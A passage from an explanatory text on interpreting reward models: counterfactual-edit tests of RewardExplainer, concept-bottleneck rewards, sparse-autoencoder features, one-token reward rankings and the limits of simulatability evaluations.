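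2. A second language model adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible.
3. The reward model scores both edited responses.
4. The reason passes if the first score has gone up and the second has gone down.

The researchers then train the explainer to favour passing reasons over failing ones. After this training, it can explain a new pair without editing.

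One of their examples uses the prompt "Why can cattle fly?" and the reason quoted above.

| Response | Edit | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower-scoring: describes cattle at length before getting to flight | Puts "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start | 0.297 | 3.031 |
| Higher-scoring: starts with "Cattle cannot fly" | Moves this statement to the end | 7.062 | 5.750 |

Both scores moved as predicted, so the reason passes the test. By the formula above, the fall of 1.31 in the second row means the model gives the original a 79% chance of being preferred to the edited version. This is fairly good evidence that the order matters, since the content hardly changed. The first edit is weaker evidence because the lower-scoring response had contained the confused phrase "While they have wings or the ability to fly", and the edit added an answer that was clear and correct as well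 as early. The score might have gone up as much if the answer had come last.

He and colleagues tested the method on three reward models, with 300 new pairs of responses and three reasons for each pair. The table shows one of these reward models and the smallest explainer.

| Source of the reasons | Passed both edits | Judge picked the higher-scoring response | Quality rating (0–2) |
|---|---|---|---|
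| Earlier method with a fixed list of attributes | 21% | 74% | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o | 36% | 75% | 1.29 |
| RewardExplainer before training on edit results | 32% | 74% | 1.33 |
| RewardExplainer after training on edit results | 48% | 92% | 1.65 |

Training on the edit results helped with all three reward models, but only 38% to 48% of the trained explainers' reasons passed both edits. The pass mark is also low, since any movement in the right direction counts. In another example, about waves, the second edit lowered the score by only 0.31. If edits moved scores up or down at random, about a quarter of reasons would pass both.

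The first column of results is a fidelity score, which measures whether the explanation is true of the reward model. A language model judge produced the other two columns. For the middle column, it was given both responses and one reason, and chose which response fitted the reason better. The explainer had written each reason after seeing which response scored higher, so the judge only had to recognise which response the reason described. A figure of 92% therefore doesn't show that the explanations make the reward model predictable. A better test would be whether someone who had read the reasons for some pairs could predict the scores for others.

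### General rules without weights

He and colleagues also combined the reasons from 100 pairs into 15 general preferences of one reward model. According to the list, the model favours answers that minimise unnecessary commentary, but also answers that add broader context, are friendly, or end by restating the main point. Each of these may be true in some cases, but the list recovers only something like features, without their weights, so a person who read all of it could not tell whether a short answer would beat a friendly, wide-ranging one.

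The researchers also used the reasons to improve the reward model. They looked for cases where the model disagreed with human preferences and a reason had passed both edits. They added the suspect behaviour, such as padding, to responses that people had rejected, and trained the model to keep rejecting them. On a benchmark of tricks that fool reward models, one model's score rose from 70.2 to 78.7. An equal amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2, so the reasons account for only about 2.5 of the 8.5 points.

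### Scoring named qualities first

Another approach is to design the reward model so that people can read part of its calculation. Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, built a model that first scores ten named qualities, or *concepts*: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, safety and readability. The reward for response y to prompt x is a weighted sum of these scores:

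r(x, y) = w₁(x)c₁(x, y) + … + w₁₀(x)c₁₀(x, y)

This looks like the delivery robot's reward, except that the weights depend on the prompt. Suppose, in a made-up example, that one answer beats another by 0.6 on correctness but loses by 0.4 on readability, and they are equal on everything else. For a question about medicine, the weights might be 0.8 for correctness and 0.2 for readability, and the first answer would win by 0.40. For a bedtime story, the weights might be 0.2 and 0.8, and the second would win by 0.20. A person can see which quality decided each case, but knowing the weights for one prompt doesn't give them the weights for the next.

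The model also estimates how uncertain each concept score is, which could help someone who wants to correct it.

Labelling every pair of responses on ten qualities would be expensive, so Laguna and colleagues used the model to select which labels to collect. The most successful rule picked the labels expected to reduce the model's uncertainty most. With this rule, the model learned to judge the qualities faster than with randomly chosen labels, but its accuracy at predicting the preferred response stayed about the same.

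GPT-4o supplied the concept labels, so "accuracy" here means agreement with another language model. The researchers then calculated the preference labels as a weighted sum of the concept labels. A weighted-sum model was therefore bound to fit the data, and its success does not show that ten concepts are enough to capture what people prefer. The researchers did not test whether the concept scores helped people understand the reward.

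A score named "helpfulness" may also measure other things. Laguna and colleagues cite evidence that concept scores in models of this kind can carry other information. If the helpfulness score also rose with length, an answer could win because it was long, but people would read in the explanation that it won because it was helpful. Even when the name is accurate, the explanation doesn't show how the network computes the score.

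### Features and examples from inside the model

Some researchers look for features in the network instead of choosing them in advance. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes a reward model that includes a *sparse autoencoder*, a component that re-expresses the network's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a very large set. People can then trace a score back to those few features. *SAFER* (2025) applies the same tool to an existing reward model to find features related to safety, and tests them by using them to corrupt or clean up preference data. These tests show whether the features are connected with the model's behaviour, but not whether people can predict that behaviour from a list of features.

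Engineers can also trace a high reward to the training data. *Explainable reinforcement learning from human feedback to improve alignment* (2025) starts from a chatbot's bad response and looks for the training comparisons that contributed to its high reward. The reasoning is simplest when the reward is linear in the network's internal features. If the response's features are halfway between those of two training comparisons with rewards of 2 and 4, its reward must be 3. An engineer could then inspect those two comparisons without having to name the features, but would still have to work out what the comparisons have in common.

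### Scoring every one-token answer

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) avoided choosing examples by having ten openly available reward models score every possible one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a unit of text that a language model processes, such as a word, part of a word or a piece of computer code. The models had vocabularies of about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens.

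Two models from the same developer gave very different rankings. One had words such as "love", "wonder" and "hope" near the top, and mostly violent words and slurs at the bottom. The other put "freedom" first and gave many of its lowest scores to fragments of code. Across the ten models, the rankings were positively correlated but varied a good deal. Models tended to have more similar rankings if they had similar positions on a public leaderboard or were built on the same language model. A developer who swaps one highly rated reward model for another may therefore change more than they realise.

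Some of the lowest scores went to words for groups of people. The second model gave "homosexuals" −11.31, close to the lowest score in its vocabulary. Christian and colleagues suggest that such words appear disproportionately in the rejected responses of the training data, so a model trained to avoid harmful text learns to give the words themselves low scores. A word for a group of people is an odd answer to this question, which could explain a low score, but not why it ranked below most of the meaningless fragments. Someone studying a few ordinary conversations would probably have missed this.

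The scores also depended on the question's phrasing. When the researchers asked for the best thing ever, most models distinguished more sharply between positive words than between negative ones. When they asked for the worst thing, the pattern reversed on average, although only five of the ten models showed this reversal. Some answers, including "depends", scored well on both questions. So a person can't learn one value for a word and apply it everywhere, just as they can't for mud whose value depends on where it is.

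More common words also tended to score higher. After allowing for how positive or negative each word was, this effect was significant in two of the ten models for "best", five for "greatest" and eight for "worst". The researchers think the underlying language models, which learn to predict likely text, may influence the rewards.

The token rankings need no fidelity score because they are the reward model's actual outputs. But few real answers are one token long. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows more than 16 billion two-token answers, so for longer answers Christian and colleagues had to use a search that cannot check them all. They also compared the rewards with about 1.8 million choices that internet users had made between pairs of people, things and ideas. This comparison tests whether the rewards match people's values, but not whether someone who has read the rankings can predict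 a model's next score.

### Can anyone predict the reward model?

This kind of test measures what researchers who study explanations of other AI systems call *simulatability*, which is how well people can predict a system's outputs from its explanations. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tests predictions before and after the explanation to separate the improvement from what the predictor already knew. He, Laguna, Christian and their colleagues did not give people such a test for their reward models.

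Large studies with people are expensive, so many researchers use programs as the predictors. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains one program with explanations and another without them, and uses the difference in their performance to estimate how useful the explanations are to people. It justifies this with earlier research that found a positive correlation between simulatability and people's evaluations of explanations.

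Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, give strong reasons to be careful with language models in this role. They asked language models to predict the outputs of text classifiers, programs that sort texts into categories such as professions or emotions. The classifier had got half of the test cases wrong, so always predicting the correct category would score 0.5. On several datasets, language models scored above 0.7 without explanations or examples of the classifier's behaviour, so they could apparently guess many of its mistakes from the task alone. Adding explanations improved their predictions only slightly, and didn't help one of the four language models.

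The content of the explanation sometimes made no difference. In one set of professions, an explanation that connected dentists with teeth and dental degrees led to the same average score, 0.712, as one that mentioned scholarships and professors.

Hiding the names of the categories did not solve the problem. When the language models had to predict "Class 0" instead of "surgeon", the most successful explanation only revealed that Class 0 meant "surgeon" and gave no information about how the classifier worked. Poché and colleagues recommend including this kind of empty explanation as a comparison and testing more cases that the system gets wrong.

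Both problems could easily occur with reward models. A language model asked to guess which of two answers a reward model prefers will often be right if it simply picks the better answer, so the cases that matter are those where the reward model prefers the worse one. An explanation written for a particular pair can also reveal which answer the reward model prefers, as may have happened with RewardExplainer's 92% result.

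Language models and people can also disagree about which explanations are good. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026), human and language-model raters agreed on the rank of only one condition, the baseline. Both gave higher ratings to longer explanations, which is a reason to be wary of ratings from either. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies people's decisions instead of their ratings. Participants judged whether a person or an AI had written a text. For AI-written texts, they were right 65.3% of the time when the explanation pointed to wording associated with AI, and 37.3% when it pointed to wording associated with people. The texts also differed, so the explanations may not account for the whole gap. But a language-model judge's preferences did not match the features that went with accurate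 human decisions.

That project therefore trained its explainer with a simulator fitted to people's actual decisions. An explainer for reward models could be trained the same way, but researchers would first have to collect people's predictions of which of two new answers a reward model scores higher, both before and after they read an explanation.
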